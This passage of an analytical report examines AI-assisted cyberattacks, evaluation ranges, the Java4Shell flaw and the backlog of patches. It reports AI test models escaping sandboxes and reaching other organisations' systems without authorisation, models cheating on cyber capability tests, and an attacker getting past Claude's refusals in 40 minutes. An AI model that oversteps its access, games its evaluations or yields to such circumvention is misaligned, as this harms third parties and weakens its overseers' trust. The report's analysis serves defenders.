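The spring ranges were easier to attack than a real institution. They had no defenders and no tools for detecting or blocking an intruder, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The networks were also small, while a large bank has far more machines to search and more barriers between them. AISI built the ranges so that an attack could succeed, but a real network may have no complete route from the intruder's starting point to the valuable records.

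Alarms could greatly reduce the success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried an independent 5 per cent chance that staff would notice and remove the intruder. Only 19 per cent of attacks would then reach the end unnoticed. Given Mythos Preview's success rate of six in ten, about 12 per cent of attempts would succeed, and the cost of each success would rise to between $43,000 and $86,000. A well-funded criminal group might still consider that a good price for control of a bank's network. But failed attempts also warn the victim, who can then close the route before the next attempt.

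Models may also score well by cheating. According to the index of AISI publications, AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. If a model reaches the goal by a shortcut that exists only in the test, its score overstates what it could do elsewhere. ExploitGym's extra check on each success is meant to catch such shortcuts.

Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. AISI used a simple set-up for its time-horizon tests, and Mythos Preview was still improving on the ranges when it reached the 100-million-token limit. The models also worked alone, whereas a criminal could choose the target, supply a stolen password and step in whenever the model got stuck.

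Attackers have already used AI against live systems, as Crisanto and colleagues describe, and tests that went wrong provide further evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Companies normally relax their models' safeguards for such tests, however. After this disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet, while the models had been told that they were in a simulation.

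These incidents show that AI agents can get into systems that weren't built for testing. They don't provide a success rate for attacks on banks or hospitals, because the models didn't systematically try to enter a representative set of institutions.

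## What have attackers done with AI so far?

Attackers have used AI to copy huge numbers of government records, to spy on organisations in several countries and, in at least one reported case, to find and exploit a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker). In most documented cases, though, AI has sped up work that criminals already knew how to do. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly traced an outage at a bank or hospital to a flaw that AI found.

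### The breach of nine Mexican agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies and copied more than 150 gigabytes of data on up to 195 million people. Crisanto and colleagues summarise the investigation by the company Gambit Security. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records presumably include duplicates and people who have died or moved away. The stolen data included tax records, 15.5 million vehicle registrations and almost six million property records, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) reports that the attacker also reached patient files.

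The attacker relied on two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gambit attributed about 75 per cent of the remote hacking activity to Claude, which wrote and ran commands. About 1,000 written requests led to more than 5,000 commands. The attacker used GPT-4.1 to interpret the results and to help turn data from 305 servers into 2,597 reports. Crisanto and colleagues note that this volume of material would normally need a team of analysts. An entry-level subscription to Claude Code costs around $20 a month, although heavy use may well have cost more.

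A person still directed the campaign and broke into several of the agencies by hand. Claude refused some requests and asked for evidence that the work was authorised, but Live Science reports that the attacker got past its safeguards in 40 minutes. Anthropic later investigated and banned the accounts, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*.

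The attacker exploited at least 20 flaws, but Gambit found that ordinary precautions could have dealt with many of the weaknesses. These precautions included installing patches, changing passwords, segmenting networks and monitoring individual machines for suspicious activity. The case is therefore better evidence that AI lets one person do the work of a team than that AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them.

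The known damage was to confidentiality. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said the attacker could just as easily have deleted all the data and left the systems unrecoverable. This is a judgement about something that did not happen, from a company that sells security and had announced $61 million in funding the week before it publicised the breach.

Some details are disputed. Live Science describes a small group of attackers, but Crisanto and colleagues describe a single attacker. ThaiCERT's early account, *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools*, lists at least ten victims, including a financial institution, while later summaries list nine government agencies. Mexico's tax authority, its electoral institute and the state of Jalisco all denied being breached, according to Rankiteo's *Monterrey Water Utility and Civil Registry of Mexico*. But Gambit had material recovered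 from the attacker's servers.

Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker who used AI while compromising more than 600 network appliances in over 55 countries, according to Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*.

### Attacks that AI agents largely ran

In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign that it attributed to a state-sponsored attacker. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes how Claude Code exploited flaws, stole passwords and made tactical decisions, needing human input at only a few key moments. The attacker broke into government and critical-infrastructure systems in several countries.

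Anthropic detected the activity only through its own monitoring and published no technical traces that other investigators could look for. Independent researchers therefore disputed the account, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), which describes the Mexican breach as better documented.

A case from September 2026 is closer to what the vulnerability-discovery argument describes, because AI agents found the flaw as well as using it. According to Amazon's account in The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), the agents took full control of a university server through an open-source program that research teams use to label medical scans. The operator chose the targets and the goal but left the methods to the agents. Amazon believes the agents entered a second university's network in the same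 way but has not confirmed it.

Amazon's investigators linked the campaign to China with moderate confidence, based on the language of the operator's instructions, the time-zone settings and the choice of targets. An attacker could fake the language and the time zone. The investigators did not name a group or establish that a government was responsible.

When the account appeared on 21 November, the developers had not released a fix for the program. The case shows that attackers, as well as security researchers, can use AI to find zero-days in medical software. But the program was a research tool at a university, so losing it would be more likely to delay a study than surgery.

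### What banned users asked for

A few striking cases can't show how attackers usually use AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which left out many banned users. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use.

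Two thirds of the 832 accounts used AI to write malicious software, while 54 (6.5 per cent) used it to move through a network after breaking in. Attackers therefore used AI much more to prepare attacks than to carry out the later stages, which matter most for reaching a bank's or hospital's records.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the harm that the activity caused or could have caused. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. The typical account used AI for 16 techniques in both periods, so the increase came from the kind of help that people wanted.

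The rise does not mean that more attacks succeeded, because the score adds its three parts together and someone who builds working malicious software can score highly without any known victim. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also explain some of the increase. Outsiders cannot easily check the result because the accounts are anonymous and the scoring method is Anthropic's own.

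Most of the increase also seems to have been from low to medium risk. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecoms company Verizon, used an overlapping set of 793 banned accounts. Anthropic rated fewer than 1 per cent of them, at most seven accounts, as high or critical risk.

Verizon also checked how unusual the techniques were. In the median case, investigators already knew of 55 malicious programs that used the same technique. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved a technique used by at most one known program. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating and scaling up methods that defenders already knew how to detect. This is much less reassuring for a small hospital that struggles to keep up with ordinary attacks than for a well-run bank.

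Researchers disagree about how much AI helps beginners. Anthropic argues that less sophisticated attackers can now get a model to do work that used to require technical knowledge. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* finds that an attacker's skill still largely determines the results. Beginners produced working tools that they could hardly improve, while skilled attackers built effective platforms for break-ins or collected zero-days to disclose or sell. Both may be right, since Anthropic's study records what people asked a model to do and Cisco Talos looked at the quality of what attackers made.

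### How breaches begin

Verizon's report, which covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, also provides the broadest public evidence on how intruders get in. Among breaches with a known starting point, 31 per cent began with an exploited flaw, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. The share that began with stolen credentials, such as passwords, fell from 22 to 13 per cent. Flaws had not overtaken credentials before in the report's 19 years. Mandiant also found in its investigations that the share for exploited flaws was close to 31 per cent.

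The dates don't support attributing this to AI. The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, and Anthropic didn't announce Mythos Preview until April 2026. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) makes the same objection and points instead to organisations' slowness in patching known flaws. AI may still have contributed, since attackers were already using earlier models in 2025, but Verizon's figures cannot separate any contribution from other causes.

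Part of the shift also comes from a change in how Verizon counts breaches. It added a category for pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to trick someone into helping, often by phone. Some cases that would previously have counted as stolen credentials now fall into this category. Under the old method, the share for stolen credentials would have been 16 per cent, so the new category explains three of the nine percentage points it fell. Verizon also collected more data on large extortion and espionage campaigns, which would have raised the share of breaches that began with a flaw if those campaigns relied heavily on exploits.

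The age of the flaws is further evidence against a simple AI explanation. Verizon examined 991 flaws that attackers had used in the past year, all from the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers used nearly half of them almost every day, and about 80 per cent of those had received their CVE identifiers before 2024. These older flaws had been public for two years or more, so attackers did not need AI to discover them.

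Heavy use of AI also does not guarantee more successful attacks. Phishing, which uses deceptive messages to obtain passwords or install malicious software, made up 44 per cent of the AI-assisted entry techniques in Anthropic's data. But phishing started 16 per cent of breaches in Verizon's data, the same share as the year before. AI may have made phishing messages more fluent without fooling many more employees.

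Verizon's own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), goes further than this evidence. It states that attackers are using AI to cut the time needed to exploit known flaws from months to hours. If this is right, fast patching is more urgent, but it would not show that attackers were discovering flaws with AI, because other people had already found and published these flaws.

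Stolen passwords also remain more important than the 13 per cent figure suggests, because it covers only the first step of each breach. Attackers used stolen credentials at some stage in 39 per cent of breaches. An intruder who enters through a software flaw may still need an employee's password to reach the payment system or patient records, so stronger logins can stop some of these attacks.

### Has exploitation surged since Mythos?

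Criminals do not seem to have quickly turned the flood of newly disclosed flaws into attacks in 2026, which should have caused a jump in the number of flaws under attack. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reported a clear increase in patches by 1 September, but no widespread exploitation of the flaws they repaired. VulnCheck's November count is consistent with that, since attackers were known to have exploited only two of the CVEs publicly credited to Anthropic. The medical-imaging attack, which became public later that month, shows that the danger is real, but it involved one confirmed server and one suspected network, far too few to indicate a surge.

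However, Martin's statement is three months old, and no newer survey of breaches is as broad as Verizon's. If Verizon keeps its usual schedule, its next report will cover November 2025 to October 2026 and will be the first to include the months after Mythos Preview appeared. Until then, the evidence that old flaws and weak logins still account for many breaches comes mostly from before the surge in flaws found by AI. The Mexican breach, which ended in February, also fits that older pattern.

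Hospitals were under heavy attack before the surge. The FBI recorded 460 ransomware attacks on American health care in 2025, more than on any other critical sector, with manufacturing next at 355, according to Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*. The article warns that criminals and states are worsening the problem by using AI to find flaws and write malicious software. That may be true of the overall trend, but the article doesn't link any particular hospital outage to a flaw that AI discovered.

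### Why it is hard to tell whether AI was involved

Investigators usually see what an intruder did, but seldom whether AI helped. A hospital's logs may show which commands ran on a server but not whether a person or a model wrote them. Criminals have little reason to say which tools they used. Even if investigators establish that a model wrote an exploit, they may not know who found the flaw, because the attacker could have bought the information or read about it.

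AI companies can see more, but only among their own users. Anthropic can examine what someone asked Claude but not what the same person asked a rival's model. The Mexican attacker divided the work between two companies' products, so neither company's records would have shown the whole operation. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company.

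Several of the best-documented cases became public because the attackers were careless. Gambit's researchers learned of the Mexican campaign from material on the attacker's servers, and Amazon found the control panel for the university attack open on the internet. More careful attackers would not leave such evidence, so the public record probably understates how often attackers use AI and may make them look less competent than they are.

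Crisanto and colleagues cite a figure from the security firm CrowdStrike showing that AI-enabled attacks increased by 89 per cent in 2025. The count could have risen because attackers used AI more often or because investigators became better at recognising it.

Counting exploited flaws avoids some of these difficulties, since a large wave of attacks would be noticeable whichever tools the attackers used. The absence of a reported wave by September is therefore stronger evidence than the small number of confirmed AI cases. But attacks can take a long time to become public. The public account of the university break-in came two months after it happened, and a hospital that has recovered from an attack may never publish how the intruder got in.

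## Can repairs keep pace with discovery?

In open-source software, repairs have not kept pace so far. Between late May and early November 2026, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month to the maintainers of open-source programs, who patched about 100 a month. Large companies that repair their own code seem to do better. But a patch protects customers only once they install it, and organisations were already falling further behind on installing patches before AI began to find flaws in large numbers.

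### From report to repair

When a person or a model finds a possible flaw, somebody has to check that it is real. The security firms that review Anthropic's findings in open-source software reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers.

Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately, so that the maintainers can write a patch before attackers hear of it. Anthropic explains that, by convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery. If a patch comes out sooner, the finder publishes about 45 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it.

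The maintainers decide whether the report describes a real security problem. If it does, they write a patch, test that it doesn't break anything else and release a new version. Companies that use the component in their own products must then update, test and release those products too. Finally, IT staff at each bank or hospital must find every affected machine, test the update and install it, which often means restarting a system that people are using.

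Much of the delay comes from human review, which Anthropic describes as the step that limits how many flaws it can report. By 2 November, security firms had confirmed 6,009 of its findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by that route. The remaining findings included duplicates, bugs that maintainers were unlikely to fix, and real flaws that nobody had yet had time to report.

Anthropic also sends many reports without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers ask for them. These made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports it had sent by November. Maintainers get these reports sooner but have to weed out the false alarms themselves, while also dealing with a large number of poor AI-written reports from other people. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

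Writing the repairs seems to be a smaller obstacle. In May, Anthropic launched a tool that companies can use to scan their own programs and draft repairs. Within three weeks, customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, Anthropic knew of only 97 patches for the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. The comparison is rough, because the customers' flaws may have been easier to repair. But Anthropic plausibly attributes the difference to companies being able to fix their own code without private reports or waiting for a volunteer.

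### Why a patch also helps attackers

Releasing a patch puts customers who have not yet installed it in more danger, because it reveals that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. Anyone can compare the new version of the program with the old one and see which lines changed. An attacker who could never have found the flaw among a million lines of code may then have only 20 to study.

Some maintainers release patches without a public security notice, which gives attackers less information about the flaw. This only partly solves the problem, because customers then have less reason to install the patch quickly.

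AI can help attackers move faster. Crisanto and colleagues write that the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it has shrunk from weeks to minutes. That may be true of the fastest cases, but they give no data on typical ones.

The effect of faster attacks depends on how quickly an organisation installs patches. Suppose a bank takes 30 days and attackers need 21 days to turn a new patch into an exploit. The bank is then exposed for nine days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days, the bank is exposed for 27 days, three times as long. A hospital that takes 60 days would see its exposure rise from 39 days to 57, an increase of less than half. The hospital is still in more danger, but the bank has lost more of the benefit of patching quickly. To get back to nine days of exposure, the bank would have to install patches within 12 days of release.

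### How the backlog grows

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic also said that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, but that average can include only finished repairs. Many of the reports were just weeks old, so the slowest repairs were not yet counted.

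Suppose maintainers repair 75 serious flaws a month. They would clear the 455 open flaws in about six months if no new reports arrived. But Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws of similar severity that it had not yet reported. Repairing those too would extend the work to about 17 months, even if no one found any more.

The table shows how a backlog of 455 would change with different numbers of new reports, if repairs stayed at 75 a month.

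| New reports per month | Open flaws after six months | Open flaws after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 305 | 155 |
| 75 | 455 | 455 |
| 150 | 905 | 1,355 |

With 50 new reports a month, maintainers would need about 18 months to catch up, three times as long as if no new reports arrived. With 75 a month, they would never catch up, and each new flaw would wait an average of about six months behind 455 others, even if the repair itself took an afternoon.

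Real maintainers can repair the most dangerous flaws first, and the flaws are spread across hundreds of projects rather than held in a single queue. A well-staffed project may fix its flaws within days, but one whose only maintainer has lost interest may never fix them.

Later counts show that reports arrived faster than repairs. These counts include flaws of every severity, so they are larger than the 530 and 75 above.

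| Anthropic's open-source reports | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. At the average pace of those five months, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even with no new reports.

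In May, Anthropic said the patch count was low because most reports were recent, it had probably missed some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. It expected many more patches soon, and 532 followed. But by November, even the newest of the May reports were more than five months old. If all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39 per cent of those flaws. The age of the reports therefore explains much less of the backlog than it did in the spring.

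The backlog probably looks worse than it is, because it includes false alarms and bugs that maintainers may reasonably leave alone. Many reports also repeated Anthropic's own earlier findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic removed these duplicates from the November totals. The May total may therefore have been too high, and the true share of early reports with a patch could be above 39 per cent.

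The number of reports understates how fast the models find flaws, because Anthropic considers how busy maintainers already are when it decides whom to contact. Maintainers are falling behind even though Anthropic limits the reports it sends, and other companies are searching the same programs for flaws.

Large software makers have more money and control their own code. The large batches of repairs from Mozilla and Oracle show that such companies can fix many flaws quickly. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. However, these companies publish how many flaws they have repaired but rarely how many are still open, so outsiders can't tell whether they are keeping up.

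### Installing the patches

Even when software makers respond quickly, their customers have more updates to install. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which should be the most urgent to repair. Crisanto and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before.

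This decline came before the surge in AI discoveries, which therefore reached organisations that were already struggling.

A lower percentage does not necessarily mean that IT staff did less work. An organisation that repaired 38 of 100 flaws one year and 39 of 150 the next would have gone from 38 to 26 per cent while repairing one more flaw. Full repair is also a strict standard. A hospital that had patched 990 of its 1,000 affected computers would presumably not meet it. That hospital would be much safer than one that had patched none, although an intruder may need only one of the ten unpatched computers.

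These figures strengthen the claim that discovery outruns repair. But if organisations leave most known and exploited flaws at least partly open, attackers have plenty to use without any new discoveries. AI adds the most danger when it finds a flaw in software that well-run organisations had kept up to date, as happened with Java in November.

### Java4Shell

Java is a programming language that banks, hospitals and governments use widely. Java programs depend on separate software called the Java runtime, so a mistake in the runtime can affect thousands of otherwise unrelated programs. On 17 November 2026, the American security company Calif announced such a mistake and named it Java4Shell. In some circumstances, an attacker could use it to take control of a server without a password.

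A researcher at Calif used AI to find the flaw in an hour and build the first working exploit in two more, with less than $200 in AI usage, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*. The figures come from Calif and leave out the researcher's salary and years of experience. They also cover only the first exploit. Calif said there was no universal exploit, so attacking other programs would take further work.

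Oracle, which owns Java, released a patch on the day of the announcement, but the first public sign of trouble had appeared 161 days earlier. CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) traces the problem back to 9 June, when a user publicly reported unexplained crashes that later turned out to come from the same mistake. Another contributor identified the cause on 8 September. Calif reported the flaw to Oracle on 24 October, and Oracle released the patch 24 days later. An attacker who investigated the crashes before the patch could have found the flaw too.

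On the evening of 17 November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) called for immediate patching. South Korea's presidential office held an emergency meeting, and German and British authorities also urged organisations to update, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Governments warn Java flaw leaves computer systems open to hackers*.

American hospitals began checking their internal networks, medical devices and internet-facing programs. John Riggi, who advises the American Hospital Association on cyber security, said hospital technology departments were racing to "patch before they hack." As of 18 November, the association knew of no harm to hospital operations apart from the work of responding, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026). Nobody had published a count of hospitals that had finished patching.

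That work takes staff time even without an attack, and making flaws easier to find does not reduce it. If 1,000 hospitals each spent 20 staff hours finding and updating their copies of Java, they would spend 20,000 hours responding to a flaw that one researcher found in an hour.

#### Why fewer systems were at risk than the headlines suggested

Calif pointed out that about 90 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, use Java, but far fewer systems were open to attack. Arntz (2026), in *Java4Shell*, explains that an attack required several conditions at once. The computer needed a certain kind of processor and a fairly recent version of Java, and it had to run a program that passed data from outsiders to the faulty part of Java. The attacker also needed an exploit made for that particular program.

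Suppose, for illustration, that half of an organisation's Java systems had the right processor, half had an affected version and one in five passed on outside data in the necessary way. If these conditions were independent, only 5 per cent would be vulnerable. But the conditions may well occur together, because a newly built system is likely to have both a recent processor and a recent version of Java. CrowdSec also warns that many of the servers that cloud companies rent out have the right kind of processor.

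The severity scores reflect some of this disagreement. Oracle rated the flaw high, at 8.1, and described it as difficult to exploit. Calif rated it critical, at 9.2, but used a newer version of the scoring system, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Neither score shows whether a given hospital was at risk.

#### What attackers had done by the end of November

Strangers, possibly attackers, started looking for vulnerable systems almost immediately. By 19 November, security companies had seen both probing and attempts to exploit the flaw, but had confirmed no successful attack (Kovacs, 2026, *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*).

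On 30 November, CrowdSec still saw no mass exploitation of the flaw. About 16,000 of its customers' installations were using an improved rule for spotting attacks, and between 25 and 29 November they reported only one request that matched it, from an address CrowdSec considers safe. CrowdSec's public tracker counted 20 to 35 suspicious addresses a day over the same period, probably because it uses a looser definition, but that is also far from a mass attack. CISA had not added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities by 27 November.

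Outages also hit JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the US aviation authority in November, and some people suspected a connection. Silverman writes in *How Java4shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations* that there is no evidence for one. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and said it had no evidence of a cyber attack.

So far, defenders have had more time than the three-hour exploit suggested. It probably helped that the exploit was difficult to adapt to each program, and that Calif held back its exploits for individual products until users had a chance to upgrade. Both advantages may fade as other people work out how to use the flaw. An organisation that takes the usual 30 to 60 days to complete a round of patching would finish between 17 December and 16 January, so many systems may still be vulnerable. Data designed to reveal mass exploitation could also miss a careful attack on one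 bank.

Java4Shell is good evidence that AI can find flaws very cheaply, even in software that many experts have examined, but weaker evidence that this leads quickly to harm. The finder reported the flaw privately, and Oracle, a large company, had a patch ready before the public announcement. A criminal who found it first would not have warned Oracle, and every vulnerable organisation would have had no patch to install.

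### Copies that nobody has listed

Patching Java is harder than updating one program, because suppliers often include their own copy of Java in their products. CISA warned that these copies might not appear separately in an organisation's software list. A hospital could update every copy it knows about and still have a vulnerable one inside a scheduling system or network equipment.

The hospital usually can't repair such a copy by itself. Replacing it without the supplier's approval might break the product or end the supplier's support, so the hospital has to wait for the supplier's fix. Kovacs reported that two days after Oracle released its patch, several large suppliers were still working on fixes for their own products.

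The slowest supplier determines when a hospital's systems are fully repaired. If 38 of a hospital's 40 suppliers take a week to release an update and the other two take three months, the average wait is about 11 days, but a known flaw stays on the hospital's network for three months. Some medical devices never receive an update.

Organisations can reduce the danger while they wait. According to Inquisitr, CISA's suggestions include repairing internet-facing systems first, restricting who can reach the others and watching for unexpected crashes. Security companies can also block requests that look like an attack. CrowdSec, which sells this kind of protection, released a blocking rule about 14 hours after Oracle's patch, and more than 15,000 installations had it within a week. But CrowdSec had to refine the rule six days after its release, and blocking requests does not fix the flaw itself.

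### The costs of patching faster

Financial supervisors in several countries now ask firms to patch software faster in response to faster attacks. According to Crisanto and colleagues, authorities increasingly regard scheduled rounds of patching as too slow. Australia's securities regulator, for example, has told firms to patch faster and to reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach. The US government has also set up a clearing house to coordinate repairs.

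Organisations have good reason to test updates before installing them, because an update can stop two programs from working together or change a setting that another system relies on. "Patching that much, that quickly, makes systems less stable," Karolis Kaciulis of the software company Surfshark told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

The risk of a serious failure grows with the number of updates, even if each one is as reliable as before. If one update in 200 causes such a failure, a hospital that installs ten a month would expect a failure about every 20 months. If AI finds enough flaws to raise the number to 60 updates a month, the hospital would expect a failure about every three months. Failures would be more frequent still if it also skipped some of its tests to save time.

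Two outages in the week of Java4Shell show that software updates can themselves cause disruption. On 17 November, an internal update at Apple disrupted iCloud and Apple Pay, which the company restored the next day. The outlet that published Greig's article reported that a software patch had also disrupted the internal network of the US National Security Agency, according to the director of national intelligence. Neither account makes clear whether the change was meant to repair a security flaw, so the outages can't be blamed on hurried security work.

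Precautions can also interrupt services. In October, Calif disclosed a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Governments and companies around the world took sites offline while they secured them. For people who needed those sites, the immediate effect was much like that of an attack that took them down. However, the owners could choose when to shut the sites down and could restore them with their data intact.

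Whether a quick patch is worth the risk depends on the system. A public-facing server with a flaw that attackers are already using should usually be patched at once, because a failed update is normally easier to reverse than a break-in. For a system deep inside the network that only a few employees can reach, a week of testing first may be safer. If staff treated all 60 updates in a month as emergencies, they would have less time for the few that really are.

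Installing patches can also require planned outages. Crisanto and colleagues cite the Institute of International Finance, a trade body for financial firms, which wants banks to install urgent patches outside their normal maintenance periods. It argues that people should accept more planned downtime as a sign of responsible security rather than a failure. A bank can often warn its customers and pause a service early on a Sunday morning. An emergency department can't count on being empty at any hour, so its staff need another way to see patients' records while the computers restart.

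## Does cheap discovery help attackers or defenders more?

Cheap discovery of software flaws probably helps attackers more for now, especially against organisations that install patches slowly, but it could favour defenders in the long run. The ESRB reached the same judgement about finance in July 2026. When both sides can find the same flaws, the outcome depends more on whether defenders repair them before attackers use them than on who has the better model.

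### One way in

Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that cheaper tools can shift the advantage to attackers even if both sides adopt them equally quickly, because defenders have to protect every system while attackers need only one way in. Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes. If nine of ten AI-written exploits fail, the attacker loses a little money, but a hospital that installs ten AI-written patches could lose its pharmacy system if one is faulty. Defenders have to check every finding and test every repair, and CERT-EU warns that this work stays slow even when discovery is fast.

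Old systems add to the imbalance. The ESRB points out that banks depend on legacy systems built without security in mind, on suppliers that may be slow to adopt AI, and on open-source projects that can't keep up with the reports they receive. Rules about testing and uptime slow banks down further. According to Google figures cited by CERT-EU, attackers in 2018 took an average of 63 days to start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw. The latest estimate is minus seven days, meaning that exploitation begins, on average, a week before the patch exists. However, that average covers only exploited flaws, and a few long-running secret attacks can lower it substantially.

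*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine what happens when attackers can make huge numbers of attempts. If an institution has n layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and intrusion alarms, and each fails with probability p, one attempt gets through all of them with probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. Ten weak layers that each fail 43 per cent of the time would have a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping all of five attempts. Stopping a million attempts equally reliably would take about 25 such layers, so the defender could offset a 200,000-fold increase in attempts with two and a half times as many layers.

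That calculation assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures. Lohn also models attackers who, once they have beaten a layer, can beat it every time. The layers then only delay an attack, and the defender has to notice it and repair whatever the attacker has broken. With 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to beat, and a 5 per cent chance of detecting each attempt, the chance that even one of 100,000 attackers gets through is less than 5 per cent.

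But if the chance of detection fell to 2.5 per cent, at least one attack would almost certainly succeed under the same formula. The model uses no data from real networks, and it assumes 15 barriers that fail independently, which few small hospitals have. The model suggests that cheap, numerous attacks are a much greater threat to institutions with poor monitoring than to those that watch their networks closely.

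### What defenders can do that attackers can't

A software company can search its own source code before release. Attackers usually have to work from the finished program, which is harder to read. If the company finds a flaw first, one patch can remove it for every customer who installs the update, whereas an attacker has to break into each customer separately. According to CERT-EU, every repaired flaw is permanently closed to attackers.

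Defenders don't need the most advanced model to benefit. CERT-EU built a testing system from publicly available models before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its agents look for flaws in a running program, confirm they are real and draft patches. AI can also help after a break-in. According to Crisanto and colleagues, AI helped Hugging Face notice the July break-in by OpenAI's test models, then went through over 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

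These advantages are weaker for open-source software, because attackers can read the same code as its maintainers. They are also weaker for equipment already in use. Searching new scanner software for flaws before release does not protect a scanner that a hospital bought ten years ago if the supplier no longer updates it.

### Do flaws run out?

Finding and fixing flaws makes a program much safer only if it removes a large share of them. Repairing 50 serious flaws halves the number attackers can use if the program has 100, but changes almost nothing if it has 100,000. Each patch also gives attackers a clue about how to attack customers who have not installed it.

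Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used a database of flaws found between 1997 and 2002 to test whether software runs out of flaws as people find them. If it did, researchers should have found fewer flaws as the software aged. When Rescorla grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Even on assumptions that favoured depletion, half of the flaws would remain after roughly two and a half to three and a half years. The data were also consistent with no depletion at all.

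In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment replied that the evidence could not rule out depletion either. Ozment found signs of depletion in OpenBSD, although later work with more data showed that it started later and went more slowly than Ozment had first predicted. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, so decades of careful human review had reduced the supply of flaws without exhausting it.

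AI could exhaust the supply of flaws much faster, because it can do years of searching in weeks. But a better model also finds flaws that earlier searches missed. In November, Mythos 5.2 found about twice as many bugs in Firefox as the previous model had, so the supply there had not run out. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether Firefox's higher rate of repairs will last. Programmers also add new flaws as they write new code, so the supply shrinks only if they remove flaws faster than they create them.

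### Do attackers find the same flaws?

Repairing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. Before AI, the chance of two people finding the same flaw seemed fairly low. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, examined 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They came from a private group that the study used as a stand-in for a government's hackers. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, though a quarter became public within about 18 months and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 per cent of the flaws the group was keeping secret.

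Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that this collection is small and may be unusual. The study also compared the group's secret flaws only with publicly disclosed ones, so it couldn't show how often a rival government had found the same flaw and kept it secret.

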